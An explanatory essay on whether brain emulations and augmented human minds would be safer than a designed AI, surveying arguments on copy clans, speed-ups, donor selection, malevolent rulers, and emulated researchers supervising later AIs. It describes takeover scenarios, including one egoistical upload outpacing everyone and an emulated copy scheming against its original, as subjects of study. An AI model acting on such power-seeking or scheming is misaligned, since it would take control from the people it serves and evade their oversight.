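# Brain Emulations as a Risk: Would Copied or Augmented Human Minds Be Selfish, Uncaring or Harmful?

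## What a brain emulation would be and what harm is feared from it

A brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Many writers call it an "upload" or "em", and the person whose brain is copied is the donor. No one has emulated a human brain. According to *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, even the brain of the roundworm *C. elegans* has not yet been emulated. A small circle of economists, philosophers and AI researchers has debated the prospect since the 1990s. An emulation would have a human character, including human faults, but it would also be a file, so people could do things with it that they cannot do with one another, such as copy it. The debate is about what ordinary selfishness or indifference to other people would lead to in such a mind.

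### From a brain to a running program

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) divide brain emulation into three capabilities: scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model.

Scanning a brain means preserving it, cutting it into pieces small enough to image, and tracking each cell from one cut face to the next. The thinnest nerve fibres can be 50 nanometres across or less, and most of the experts at the workshop behind the roadmap thought a scan would have to resolve blocks of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software then traces each cell through the images, identifies its type and its synapses (the junctions where it passes signals on), and estimates how each part responds to its inputs. The result is a detailed model of the brain's parts, with rules for how each one changes from moment to moment.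 Running it takes a large computer, a simulated body and possibly simulated surroundings. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, gives Sandberg and Bostrom's likely range for a mind running at normal speed as 10^18 to 10^25 operations a second. The range is wide presumably because the computation required rises steeply with the level of detail, and nobody knew how much detail emulating a mind takes.

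Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation has only some of the properties of the original, while an emulation has all the relevant ones, including the inner workings that produce the behaviour. Noise may make a brain emulation act differently on a given day from the person whose brain was copied, but only within the range expected of that person.

Builders could emulate a mind without understanding it, which bears on whether the result would be safe. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compares the process to moving a program onto a new machine. A programmer can do this without understanding the program, as long as he understands the language it is written in. So a laboratory could have a working person on its computers and not know which parts of the model make that person kind.

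An emulation can also succeed to different degrees. At one level, it behaves like some human being, though not necessarily the donor. At the next, it resembles the donor's brain more than any other and keeps most of the donor's memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom do not list values at this level, but *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) includes them in what a successful upload would preserve. Anyone who hopes to get a trustworthy emulation by choosing a trustworthy donor needs it to meet the more demanding standard, and early attempts might fall well short. Hanson expects that models with errors in details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion would mostly go mad or attempt suicide.

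Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from whether it would be the same person as the donor. He leans towards yes on the first and is unsure about the second. Most of the argument about harm does not depend on either answer, since an emulation that behaves like its donor can defraud or kill somebody whether or not it feels anything. But consciousness affects whether emulations can be victims, and people's views on surviving as a copy affect how readily they would accept deletion.

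### What can happen to a mind that is also a file

Unlike a living person, an emulation could be copied. A human worker takes nine months to gestate and two or three decades to raise and train, and Sotala puts the cost of raising a child in the United States at 216,000 to 252,000 dollars over 18 years. A copy of an emulated lawyer would already be a trained lawyer and would cost nothing beyond the hardware. The original and the copy would start out identical and diverge as their experiences differed. All the emulations descended from one donor make up a copy clan, which could have one member or a billion.

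Sotala estimates that a digital mind with the skills of the best malware writers could seize enough personal computers to run 12,000 copies of itself. He assumes a mind that needs only 10^13 operations a second, which might suit a lean AI program. The lowest figure he quotes for an emulation is 100,000 times higher, and at that figure the same computers could not run even one emulation at normal speed.

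The second difference is that an emulation can have backups. If its hardware burns, its friends can start the latest saved version on a new machine, and Hanson expects near immortality for those who can afford it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a less comfortable use, in which an employer saves a worker at peak alertness, starts a fresh copy for each short task, and deletes it when the task is over. Because no copy ever gets tired, Shulman thinks output on tasks of under an hour might rise severalfold, though this would mean deleting an enormous number of short-lived people.

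An emulation's speed-up is how many times faster it thinks than a living brain. At a speed-up of 1,000, it does about 2.7 years of thinking in a day, and a minute spent waiting for a living person to answer feels like most of a day. Hanson's 1994 example was a person about 7 millimetres tall who draws 16 watts, thinks about 260 times faster than we do, and lives under an artificial sun that rises and sets 260 times a day. Adding hardware does not always increase speed. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a computation can run in parallel, *n* processors finish it 1/((1−*f*) + *f*/*n*) times faster than one processor. If a twentieth of the work must run in sequence, the gain can never exceed twentyfold, however many processors are added. Brains work in a massively parallel way, so the sequential part may be small, but Sotala allows that extra processors might give an emulation something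 more like a larger working memory than faster thinking.

Editing, the last of the four, is the most troubling for anyone relying on the donor's good character, because copying, saving and speeding up a mind at least start from that character. Shulman suggests that engineers could alter the software to mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. He expects most such changes to leave the subject impaired or mentally ill, but with saved copies experimenters can try thousands of variants, delete the failures and build on the few that work better. Hanson had already pointed out that somebody might use the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, and rerun the experiment from the same starting point until the emulation had the values they wanted. He did not advocate this, but he thought that if it worked, someone would probably do it.

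### Copied minds and augmented minds

A copy is no cleverer than its donor, while an augmented mind is a human mind, biological or emulated, whose abilities have been raised beyond the normal range. Augmentation doesn't require emulation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists improved biological cognition and brain-computer interfaces as separate routes alongside brain emulation. Hanson's 1994 essay describes "cyborgs" with biological brains inside layers of artificial aids. He guessed that as long as our understanding of the brain stayed limited, such people would have much the same motives as before and would probably still be mortal.

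A biologically augmented person could do a great deal of damage, but she would have one body and no backups, and others could arrest her. A copy clan of ordinary people would lack her abilities but would have many members and backups, making it harder to stop by arrest. The two categories overlap. An emulation with ordinary talents and a very high speed-up would get through more thinking than any genius, and Bostrom counts running faster as one way of enhancing an upload. Sotala also mentions proposed implants that would gradually take over the work of the cortex, turning an augmented person into something close to an emulation.

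### Four kinds of harm

Bostrom's 2002 scenario combines copying a mind with augmenting it. One upload finds a way to make itself smarter, uses the gain to find further improvements, and becomes far more capable than everyone else before they can respond. It can then keep others from uploading if it wants to, and the future might be "a reflection of one particular egoistical upload's preferences". Such an upload would harm the rest of the world without hating it, by selfishly pursuing what it wants for itself and perhaps for its friends or its own copies.

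Cruelty is different because a cruel agent wants others to suffer, or is willing to use their suffering as a tool. 80,000 Hours' profile lists the fact that humans can be "untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel" as one reason to doubt that it would be entirely good for emulations to inherit human motives. Software makes cruelty easier to scale up and to hide. In Hanson's example, a thief who stole a single copy could torture millions of duplicates into working as slaves, and torturing an emulation need not leave direct physical evidence. The thief could as easily be a living person as an emulation.

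A third possibility is that emulated people would stop paying attention to the rest of humanity, without exploiting it or wishing it ill. Hanson writes that the whole world would seem sluggish to a fast upload, and he expects histories of an upload era to follow the fast minds and their affairs. Uploads who felt they were waiting most of a day for each human reply might gradually stop asking. If they also controlled the power supply and the farmland, their neglect could be fatal to the people they had forgotten. This is a guess about psychology, since no one has observed such a mind.

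Last, competition can force harm on people who would all prefer to avoid it. Shulman argues that competitors may have to adopt an alteration that makes emulations more productive but risks insanity or changed values, if falling behind would leave them unable to pay for their hardware. Wages would fall in a similar way. In Hanson's argument, a few uploads willing to copy themselves for low pay are enough to lower ordinary workers' pay too, without anyone intending it.

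These harms are worth distinguishing because the same precaution does not work against all of them. Choosing the donor carefully should help against cruelty and might help against selfishness. It would help much less against competition, because a scrupulous emulation that refuses a risky alteration may lose its place to one that accepts. Shulman, following Bostrom, divides the harms more coarsely into a takeover by emulations with objectionable values (which would include selfishness, cruelty and indifference) and unrestrained competition among emulations.

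### Unfriendly AI, the usual comparison

People who worry about emulations nearly always compare them with unfriendly AI, meaning a powerful designed AI (one that people build or train rather than copy from a brain) whose goals do not include human welfare. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Friendly AI*, gives the stock example of a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only aim is to have as many paperclips as possible. The Alignment Forum's *Unfriendly artificial intelligence* defines an unfriendly AI as one that is able to do great harm and has goals that make the harm useful, though it need not be hostile. Yudkowsky told the economist Bryan Caplan that the machine does not hate you, but you consist of atoms that it could make into paperclips. Caplan (2016), a sceptic, reprinted and answered the list of claims that included this one, and agreed at least that AIs are not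 automatically nice. Unfriendly AI is therefore the clearest case of the third kind of harm, because it has no human sympathy left to limit the harm.

Comparing brain emulations with AI is natural partly because both are software, so both can multiply and run fast. Sotala treats them together as "digital minds" and sees the main risk from either as goals very unlike humanity's combined with more power than humanity has. If their powers are similar, they differ mainly in their goals, so the comparison can be used to ask how much protection human motives offer. The comparison is imperfect, because AI designers may use any algorithm that works, and the result may be far more capable than a copied brain. It also sets a low bar, since an emulated tyrant could be much better than a paperclip maximizer and still be a catastrophe.

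A further, practical reason is that emulation and designed AI are competing ways to build very capable machines, and one might arrive first and affect the other. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon suggested that emulations might help people build a safe AI, though she did not think a world of emulations would be stable.

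### How the debate developed

Hanson's 1994 essay already contains most of the elements: the population explosion, the fall in wages, and the selection of values that suit a life of hard work and frequent copying. But he thought total wealth would rise and nearly everyone could be better off. He answered the fear that uploads might seize power by arguing that revolts are rare among groups with close ties to the rest of society, so the safest policy was to let uploads live and trade among ordinary people.

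Bostrom wrote about a single egoistical upload in 2002 and about whole populations two years later, in "The Future of Human Evolution". As Shulman summarises the worry, competition among emulations might largely remove happiness, humour and even conscious experience from the future. The 2008 roadmap grew out of a workshop held in Oxford in May 2007, which Hanson attended. It contains little about these concerns because the participants deliberately left ethics and social consequences for another occasion.

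Shulman brought the two strands together in a January 2010 Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, and a paper the same year. The paper argued that competition would favour what he called superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion to serve the group's aims. Such groups would make it easier for one power to rule the world, which raises the danger of a bad ruler but lowers the danger of a race that nobody controls. Hanson replied in a long Overcoming Bias post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He read the paper as support for a view he had been disputing with Yudkowsky, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. By 2014, Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* had surveyed the ethical questions that the workshop put off, including the treatment of emulated animals and people.

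Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* expanded the 1994 sketch into a detailed forecast of how emulated workers would live. Holden Karnofsky, whose Cold Takes essay on "digital people" draws heavily on the book, notes that Hanson aimed to predict accurately, not to entertain, and finds the book too specific in many places.

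## The case that emulated people would be safer than a designed AI

People who prefer emulations to a designed AI mostly start from the fact that nobody has to give an emulation its goals. If a woman loves her children and would be ashamed to cheat a stranger, an accurate emulation of her should love those children and feel the same shame, even if the engineers have no theory of love or shame. The builders of a designed AI have to write its goals down or train them in, and then find out whether they succeeded.

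Salamon argues that people trying to design a safe AI would probably fail. Values differ starkly between animal species, and she thinks the range of values a mind could possibly have is much wider still. Few of those values would lead a powerful AI to leave us alone, so designers would have to be very precise to produce one that does. An emulation would at least start with human goals, and billions of people with such goals already live together, more or less.

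Competence and decency may also be harder to separate in an emulation. A team in a hurry could release a designed AI that works very well but has goals nobody has checked. An emulation accurate enough to do the donor's job would probably also have much of the donor's character. This is less likely if engineers use machine learning to fill gaps in the scan, because training selects for performance and could add ability without adding any of the donor's character.

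In AI safety, "alignment" means that an AI pursues what the people it serves want. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* offers emulation as an "existence proof" that a more intelligent agent can be aligned with a less intelligent one. Its example is a copy of a person, made by scanning their brain and run faster than the original. The essay acknowledges that the copy might scheme against the original, for example if the original forced it to work all the time. Some people oppose emulation research because they fear its by-products would speed up dangerous AI, but even some of them grant that a finished and accurate emulation would be more or less aligned.

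But the existence proof covers only alignment between the donor and the copy. The copy would have whatever regard for other people the donor had. One commenter on *How much would it cost and how useful would an upload be?* holds that an upload that behaves like a human is "aligned by definition to me", because the commenter would identify with it. That doesn't seem to follow, since robbers also behave like humans.

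### Salamon and Shulman on a known quantity

Salamon and Shulman make a fuller case in their joint talk. MIRI (2014), the AI safety institute that employed them both, dates the talk to a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. They assume that the world will eventually settle into one of four stable outcomes: totalitarianism, human extinction, an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) that people control, or one that they don't. They treat emulation as an intermediate stage and ask whether going through it improves the odds of a good outcome. Salamon thinks it probably does.

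One of Salamon's main reasons is that emulated people are a "relatively known quantity", which doesn't mean that they would be kind. A bank doesn't need to believe that all its tellers are honest, because it knows roughly what tempts people and how to catch them. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* proposes using existing psychology to prepare the selection of donors in advance. It also proposes planning institutions for the emulated people with mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people do best by behaving as the designer intends. Preparing like this is much harder for a designed AI whose workings nobody has seen yet.

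Copying would also allow tests that no bank can run. An employer could test someone in a role, restart them from the saved file and test them again, until it knew very well how they behave in that role. Salamon compares the result to the Panopticon, the prison Michel Foucault wrote about in which inmates can be watched at any time, and calls it "sort of a dystopic vision". She accepts that moral objections might rule it out. Such treatment fits poorly with a case for emulations that begins with their humanity, but the predictability it offers could be useful even if the emulated people turned out to be no better than average.

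### Turning a four-year lead into 4,000 years

Salamon worries that developers in an arms race will drop safety for speed. By her figures, the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader in a similar race had the same lead, got emulations first and ran them at 1,000 times human speed, its emulated researchers would have 4,000 subjective years to design careful safety measures before the rival caught up.

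The multiplication is correct, but it only covers time spent thinking. Experiments on physical equipment would take as long as they do now, and a rival who stole a copy of the emulation would eliminate most of the lead. The speed-up is also in doubt. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates a maximum speed-up of about 5 times for early emulations.

The memo derives this figure from the time available for each step of the simulation. Its reference model updates every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips must finish one step before any of them starts the next. At a speed-up of *s*, a step can therefore last no more than 100/*s* microseconds. The memo spreads one emulation over about 20,000 chips of the H100 class (a processor used in AI data centres), because the record of the brain's synapses needs that much memory. Each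 chip takes about 11 microseconds to compute its share of the neurons. At a speed-up of 5, each step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves time to exchange signals with the other chips. At a speed-up of 10, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the computation.

With a speed-up of 5, the four-year lead becomes 20 years. The leader could also run many copies side by side, but the memo estimates that one emulation would cost around 40,000 dollars an hour, and that all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000. These are rough estimates for a detailed model of the brain on chips built for other work, so a less detailed model or purpose-built hardware might do much better. Salamon's own figure was conditional on plenty of hardware. Twenty extra years of thought would still be valuable, but they would be a much weaker reason for confidence than 4,000.

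### Emulated researchers as supervisors

Salamon makes another argument from speed, about how researchers would design an AI. Living researchers think at the same speed every year while their computers improve, so it keeps getting easier to build something by brute force without understanding it. She cites Yudkowsky's joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Emulated researchers would speed up along with their computers, so the computers would not seem to them to get any faster. They would have more thinking time for each unit of computing power, which should favour working out the theory of a design over trying a bigger one.

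Emulated people could also monitor later, less humanlike AIs, using fast copies to follow programs that run too fast for a living supervisor. *Digital people could make AI safer*, an openly speculative post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that emulated people would be cheap to consult, so AI developers could have a person check far more of what their systems do. A society with emulations would also be less outmatched in power by AI, and would already have had to learn how to police its computers, since some emulated people would be criminals.

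Much of this depends on emulations needing little computing power, but by the 2026 memo's figures they would need a lot. The chips that run one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. A person overseeing that many AIs could check samples of their work but could hardly follow all of it.

### A stage on the way to something else

Salamon and Shulman think a world of emulations would be unstable because emulated researchers could design an AI faster than living researchers could. Such a world would lead either to designed AI or to a lasting halt in research. In the meantime, a single copy clan might take over, or competition might wear away people's values.

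People would also start changing the emulations. Salamon says the brain looks like "spaghetti code", a tangled program that is hard to improve one piece at a time. But people could still change it by trial and error on saved copies, and she warns that once the editing begins, brains "can become inhuman fast".

So the two of them recommend emulated people mainly as the builders of a later AI. Somebody would still have to give that AI its goals, and the hope is that emulated researchers would have longer to work out how. Salamon reports an informal poll at a workshop of the 2009 Singularity Summit in which the vast majority of participants expected emulation to make the arrival of advanced AI safer. Those participants were hardly a representative sample, so the poll mostly shows that the view was common among enthusiasts. By the end of the talk she claimed only that faster emulation research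 was "at least worth investigating", and she was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first.

### Understanding, motives and warning

80,000 Hours lists several considerations adapted from Bostrom's 2014 book, but states them more cautiously. One is that people have so much experience of human minds that they may understand an emulation better than other kinds of AI, and so prevent behaviour they did not intend. The 2026 memo disagrees. It argues that researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model, and will have put far more effort into designing and testing it.

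They seem to mean different kinds of understanding. A manager can often tell that an employee is growing resentful without knowing anything about the employee's neurons, while a researcher can read every number inside a language model and still be unsure what it is aiming at. With an emulation, people could read the numbers and also draw on their familiarity with human psychology. 80,000 Hours therefore has the stronger argument here, as long as the emulation still has an ordinary human psychology.

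The profile claims only that an emulation of a whole brain seems more likely to have motives like that brain's, while it is often unclear what goals an advanced AI would have, if any. It also expresses concern about human selfishness and cruelty, and doubt that the brain's motives would survive in a "weird, alien digital environment".

Society would also have some warning and time to prepare, because scientists will very likely emulate a roundworm before a person. According to the memo, the most advanced worm simulation in 2026 reproduces basic movement but cannot learn, and it does not copy any individual worm. Nobody has a complete wiring map of a mouse brain.

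The warning could be short, however, if another form of AI arrives first and does the research. The memo's author thinks a very capable AI might need little more than a year to produce a human emulation, including two to four months to check the method on mice. A successful mouse emulation would show that the technique works, but not much about whether a copied human still has a conscience.

### What the argument needs to be true

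Shulman (2012) writes in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or to the human population. Copying alone would produce such emulations only if the copy is faithful, the donor is a decent person, and the emulation does not change much afterwards.

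The way a brain learns may be the hardest thing to copy accurately. According to the memo, neuroscientists understand well how a neuron responds from one millisecond to the next, but know much less about how its connections change over hours and days. Small chemical differences matter a great deal to these slower changes. Common antidepressants, for example, alter how people process emotion. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably end up like someone on a long course of drugs, according to the memo, recognisably the same person but with a changed personality and less normal control of emotion. This would be a problem for anyone relying on the emulation to keep the original person's motives, because it might pass its first interviews and go wrong later.

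The argument requires a decent donor, since accurate copying preserves vices too. Salamon told her audience that emulations "do care about your arrangement of atoms, maybe", and illustrated the point with a picture of marching soldiers. The online discussion *A world of competing human emulations* takes its full title from the claim that this is a world "I would actually want to live in". One objector replies that some humans are very poorly aligned with one another, and that even a perfect upload of such a person would be dangerous.

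The requirement that emulations change little is hard to reconcile with the lead-time argument, which has each researcher working for 4,000 years. Nobody knows what a person would care about after even 200 years of continuous thought. The project could restart each researcher from the saved file every year or so and give the new copy the old one's notes, so that no copy lived long enough to drift very far. Salamon mentions restoring saved copies as a way to keep someone's goals from changing, and adds that Big Brother could do it. But restarting would use up 4,000 one-year lives for each post, and the project would need donors who could accept that.

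Karnofsky (2021), in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, mostly assumes that emulated people are "just like us", but he still thinks the outcome could be very good or very bad, and that how people set things up at the start could permanently determine which. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, he describes a fairly pleasant version in which far-sighted regulators give emulated people full legal rights from the beginning. Each emulated person thinks like the donor at first and then diverges. Even in this version, he expects their numbers and speed to make them the dominant political and military force, and they would probably decide what life is like for people with biological brains.

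## The case that human motives are not safe enough

An emulation with ordinary human motives would still want things for itself. *3. Uploading*, a 2023 post by Roger Dearnaley in his series "AI, Alignment, and Ethics", distinguishes having human desires from caring about other people's. Two neighbours who each want a good house for their family both have human values, but they may want the same house. Dearnaley thinks people so rarely treat someone else's desires as their own that we have a special word for it, love.

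He thinks most people have a conscience and some sense of fairness, which makes them less badly misaligned than a paperclip maximizer. But others could safely trust a person with absolute power only if she wanted nothing for herself beyond the means to go on helping, and even very good parents fall short of that.

### Good behaviour among equals

Self-interested people mostly behave tolerably, partly because they need one another's work, they grow old and die, and few are powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Emulation could weaken all three restraints.

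Dearnaley worries most about unequal power. He expects that emulations, besides running fast and being copied, could merge slightly different copies of a person and exchange thoughts at a good fraction of the rate between the two halves of a brain. If they can also upgrade themselves, they are in a race to become more intelligent. For example, someone who uploads early and reaches an IQ of 1,000 is still helpless against a person with Stalin's morals who has reached 10,000. These numbers can't be literal, since IQ compares people with other people, but the example depends only on who is ahead. He doubts that a society can stay fair if its members' intelligence differs by more than a factor of two or three, unless something cleverer than all of them enforces the law.

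People also restrain themselves because they need each other. In the LessWrong discussion of a 2024 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one commenter cites Adam Smith's baker, who sells us bread out of self-interest, and argues that even entirely selfish people would trade and obey the law. Another replies that the economy relies on people following the rules when nobody is watching, and that the one per cent or so who break them already do enough damage. The baker's good conduct also depends on his need for customers. A large copy clan could supply its own engineers, lawyers and guards, so it would lose less by cheating outsiders.

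Dearnaley theorizes that societies have become more equal over the last few centuries because advancing technology lets a few angry people with technical skills do more damage, which makes it too dangerous for rulers to keep an oppressed class. A reader of his post objects that whoever controls the computers running the emulations could power down the troublemakers or copy them less often. If so, emulated workers would lose a source of bargaining power that, on Dearnaley's theory, has protected ordinary people.

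Death limits even rulers who have escaped the other restraints. Emulations would not age, so 80,000 Hours warns that they could lock in values for a very long time, with stable totalitarianism among the worst cases. Dearnaley doubts that virtual palaces and servants would satisfy an emulated dictator, because dictators also want admiration, security and other people's obedience, and they rarely retire, having made too many enemies to give up power safely.

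But emulation wouldn't remove these restraints immediately. The first emulations would run on somebody else's hardware. At the 2026 memo's estimates of cost and speed, they would depend on their owners far more than an employee depends on an employer, so the owners might at first be the ones with unequal power. Emulations of many different donors might also keep one another in check. The argument is much stronger if emulations become cheap and fast before anyone has worked out how to police them, or if one clan reaches that point well before the rest.

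The historical evidence is hard to interpret. Dearnaley says that hardly any autocrats have served their citizens well, but admits that autocrats may be a biased sample. They probably are, since people who win violent struggles for power are not typical. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, name rulers of fairly autocratic regimes whose policies were relatively good, including Mikhail Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. History is therefore a good reason not to trust a random autocrat, but weaker evidence of what a random nurse would do with the same power. Laboratory experiments can test ordinary people, but only with small and temporary differences in power.

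### Whose brains go first

Althaus and Baumann worry mainly about the small number of people who are much worse than average. They describe these people using four traits that psychologists group together as the "Dark Tetrad". Machiavellianism is manipulating others for one's own ends with indifference to morality. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt. Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's pain. Many people have a little of these traits. Althaus and Baumann call people "malevolent" if at least some of the traits are highly elevated in them, and give Hitler, Mao and Stalin as examples.

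They suspect that such people are overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, because the traits often come with a hunger for power and may help in getting it. They add that the first emulations might greatly influence the world that follows, so uploading a malevolent person's brain at that stage could be disastrous for the long-term future.

The first donors could be unrepresentative. If scanning destroys the brain, most people will refuse, and those who volunteer may be dying or unusually eager for what emulation offers. The people who pay for the project may also choose themselves. Evidence about the average person might therefore not apply to the first donors, though this doesn't make them cruel.

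Even a random choice would be risky with few donors. Suppose one person in a hundred is dangerous and a project picks ten donors at random. The chance that at least one of them is dangerous is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent. If one is dangerous and the project copies all ten equally, that donor's copies will make up a tenth of all emulations, ten times the share of dangerous people in the population. The expected share of dangerous emulations is still one in a hundred, but with so few donors there is a small chance that the actual share will be much higher.

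Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that some of their evidence is weak. Historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extremist ideology may explain atrocities better than personality does. They are "only somewhat confident" that malevolent leaders worsen broad conditions such as international conflict and corruption. Malevolent people are also hard to detect, because studies of psychopaths often use prisoners, while the most dangerous people may have the self-control to stay out of prison and the cunning to lie on a questionnaire. They conclude that somebody should develop tests that people can't fool and use them on prospective donors, not that nobody should build emulations. They see starting with well-screened donors as an unusual opportunity, but warn that competition could bring malevolence back later.

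### More ability without more concern

Greater ability can also be dangerous when the people who gain it are decent. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued this in 2008 about drugs and genetic engineering that would make people cleverer. *The perils of failing to enhance* (Fenton, 2010) summarises their argument that cleverer people would speed up science, which would give a "morally corrupt minority" more effective ways to cause great harm. In the last century, only a few states could destroy the world, using nuclear weapons. On this argument, biological weapons and other new technologies may give the same power to many more people, perhaps millions.

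The argument also applies to emulation. A thousand copies of an honest biologist could make discoveries that a dishonest reader, emulated or not, turns into a weapon. Emulation would also make a direct attack easier. Someone who wants to build a weapon today usually has to recruit other experts, any of whom might go to the police. A malevolent expert who could copy himself might staff the whole project with copies who share his aims, at least at first.

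Persson and Savulescu conclude that people urgently need moral enhancement, meaning treatment that strengthens altruism and the sense of justice, and should not pursue greater intelligence without it. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that if safe and effective moral enhancement is a long way off, there is at least one good reason to oppose making people cleverer in the meantime.

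Fenton answers that cleverer people would speed up the scientific progress that moral enhancement depends on, so holding them back could delay moral enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese develop a similar objection from the philosopher John Harris's complaint that the proposal would also delay life-saving discoveries. Emulation strengthens this reply in one way, because researchers could test a moral treatment on saved copies. But an effective treatment isn't enough if the people who most need it refuse it, and the corrupt minority seem the most likely to do so.

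Harris also believes that greater intelligence alone would do most of what is needed to make people behave better. This seems too hopeful, because people often know what they ought to do and fail to do it. It's not obvious why someone who neglects a duty would stop neglecting it if they could think five times as fast.

### Judgement in conditions it never met

In later work, Persson and Savulescu trace common-sense morality to small societies with primitive technology, and say it becomes much more demanding once people revise it for a world where their actions can affect everyone for centuries. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, has the more basic worry that human judgement may stop working in conditions very unlike those that shaped it.

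Dai set out these "human safety problems" in two posts from December 2018, both listed on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page. Machine-learning systems often go wrong on inputs unlike their training data, and an attacker can search for inputs that cause absurd mistakes. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to lack these weaknesses. A person's moral development might not keep up with a sudden gain in power, and new temptations might be irresistible, as some video games already are.

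He gives an example in the discussion of these posts. Someone discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Is it all right to shut the game down? Does it help to save the creatures first, if she never means to restart them? What if identical creatures are running on another machine? Gut feeling gives little guidance, because nobody's ancestors faced anything similar. An emulated person would face these questions about her own copies, perhaps every working day. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also treats the "unique and extreme" state of an uploaded human as a large risk, though its main objection to the research is a different one.

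Other people could exploit the weakness. Dai thinks manipulators have an advantage over defenders, because a manipulator can easily check whether the target has changed sides, while a defender has trouble telling manipulation from useful information. A manipulator who stole a copy of an emulation could also test arguments on it and then use the best one on the original.

One reply to Dai is that explicit reasoning has already served people well far outside the environment they evolved in. Another is that gut feeling can correct reasoning, for instance when a grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people. Dai accepts that the two can check each other, but says both can fail in the same direction, and he cites Nazism and cults as cases where people exploited this. It also seems relevant that people adapted to cities and industry over generations, with plenty of neighbours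 to tell them when they were going wrong, whereas a fast emulation might go through equally large changes with nobody around who could keep up.

If Dai is right, a decent donor isn't enough to make an emulation safe, because kind people can be wrong about what is kind. But he doesn't conclude that emulation is a bad idea. He suggests that emulated people living together in a familiar, sheltered virtual world could be safer than living people exposed to new technology and manipulators, and that an AI might ultimately take its goals from what the emulated people would decide after long reflection. Elsewhere he describes the dangers of developing emulation first as limited and foreseeable, and worries more that designers of a friendly AI could make a philosophical mistake nobody notices. So his worry about well-meaning people applies mainly to a mind that gets great power quickly and alone.

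### Could a cruel ruler be worse than an unfriendly AI?

A paperclip maximizer would gain nothing from tormenting people before killing them, whereas a sadist with the same power would want to keep his victims alive to torment them. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin who has an obedient, very powerful AI and can live forever through mind uploading. They consider this an existential risk, because it would end any prospect of a better future. They also consider it an "s-risk", a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, because nobody would be left to restrain the ruler. Dearnaley adds that torture, thought police and mind control would work better in a virtual world, and that most emulations would be among the victims.

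Dearnaley thinks emulation without an aligned AI is more likely to end badly than AI without emulation. He thinks most people have better motives than a paperclip maximizer, but he worries about who would win a race to self-improve, and the winner may be nothing like most people.

An emulated human ruler could be a worse gamble than a designed AI even if it were less likely to cause a disaster, because the disaster could be much worse. Suppose a designed AI would kill everyone with probability *p*, and an emulated ruler would be a sadist with probability *q*. The sadist would make a world *k* times as bad as extinction, but otherwise the emulated ruler would govern tolerably. The emulated ruler is the worse gamble if *q* × *k* is greater than *p*. With *p* at 50 per cent and *q* at 1 per cent, *k* would have to be more than 50. These numbers are invented, and *k* is the hardest to agree on.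 Someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters more than almost anything else might put *k* in the thousands.

Critics of the comparison can fairly point out that few people are sadists. A ruler who is only selfish could make everyone else comfortable while giving up very little, and might do it to be admired. But *q* has to be the share of sadists among people who win power, which may be well above their share of the population.

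The comparison also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a designed AI would be indifferent to people. Althaus and Baumann note that training might reward behaviour resembling malevolence if it proves useful, and that brain-inspired AI could pick up malevolent traits from the brains it is modelled on. Designers might also nearly succeed in making an AI care about people but get some important detail wrong. Such an AI would have a reason to keep people around, so it could do worse things to them than a paperclip maximizer would. Even without uploading, a living dictator with an obedient AI could commit most of the cruelty in Althaus and Baumann's example. Uploading mainly adds a ruler who doesn't die and victims he can copy.

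### Carlsmith on small differences in values

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith applies Yudkowsky's argument about AI to human beings. Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile. If a powerful AI had nearly all of our values but lacked, say, our dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated forever.

Carlsmith thinks the closest thing to a formal argument for this is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law (roughly, that a measure stops being a good guide once people try hard to maximize it). Let *V* be how good an outcome really is, and *U* a slightly wrong measure of it. Among familiar outcomes, *U* and *V* are correlated. A very powerful agent searches a far larger range of outcomes for the one with the highest *U*. If *U* and *V* are no longer correlated in that larger range, we can't infer anything about *V* from a maximal *U*, and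 we should expect the outcome to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth roughly nothing.

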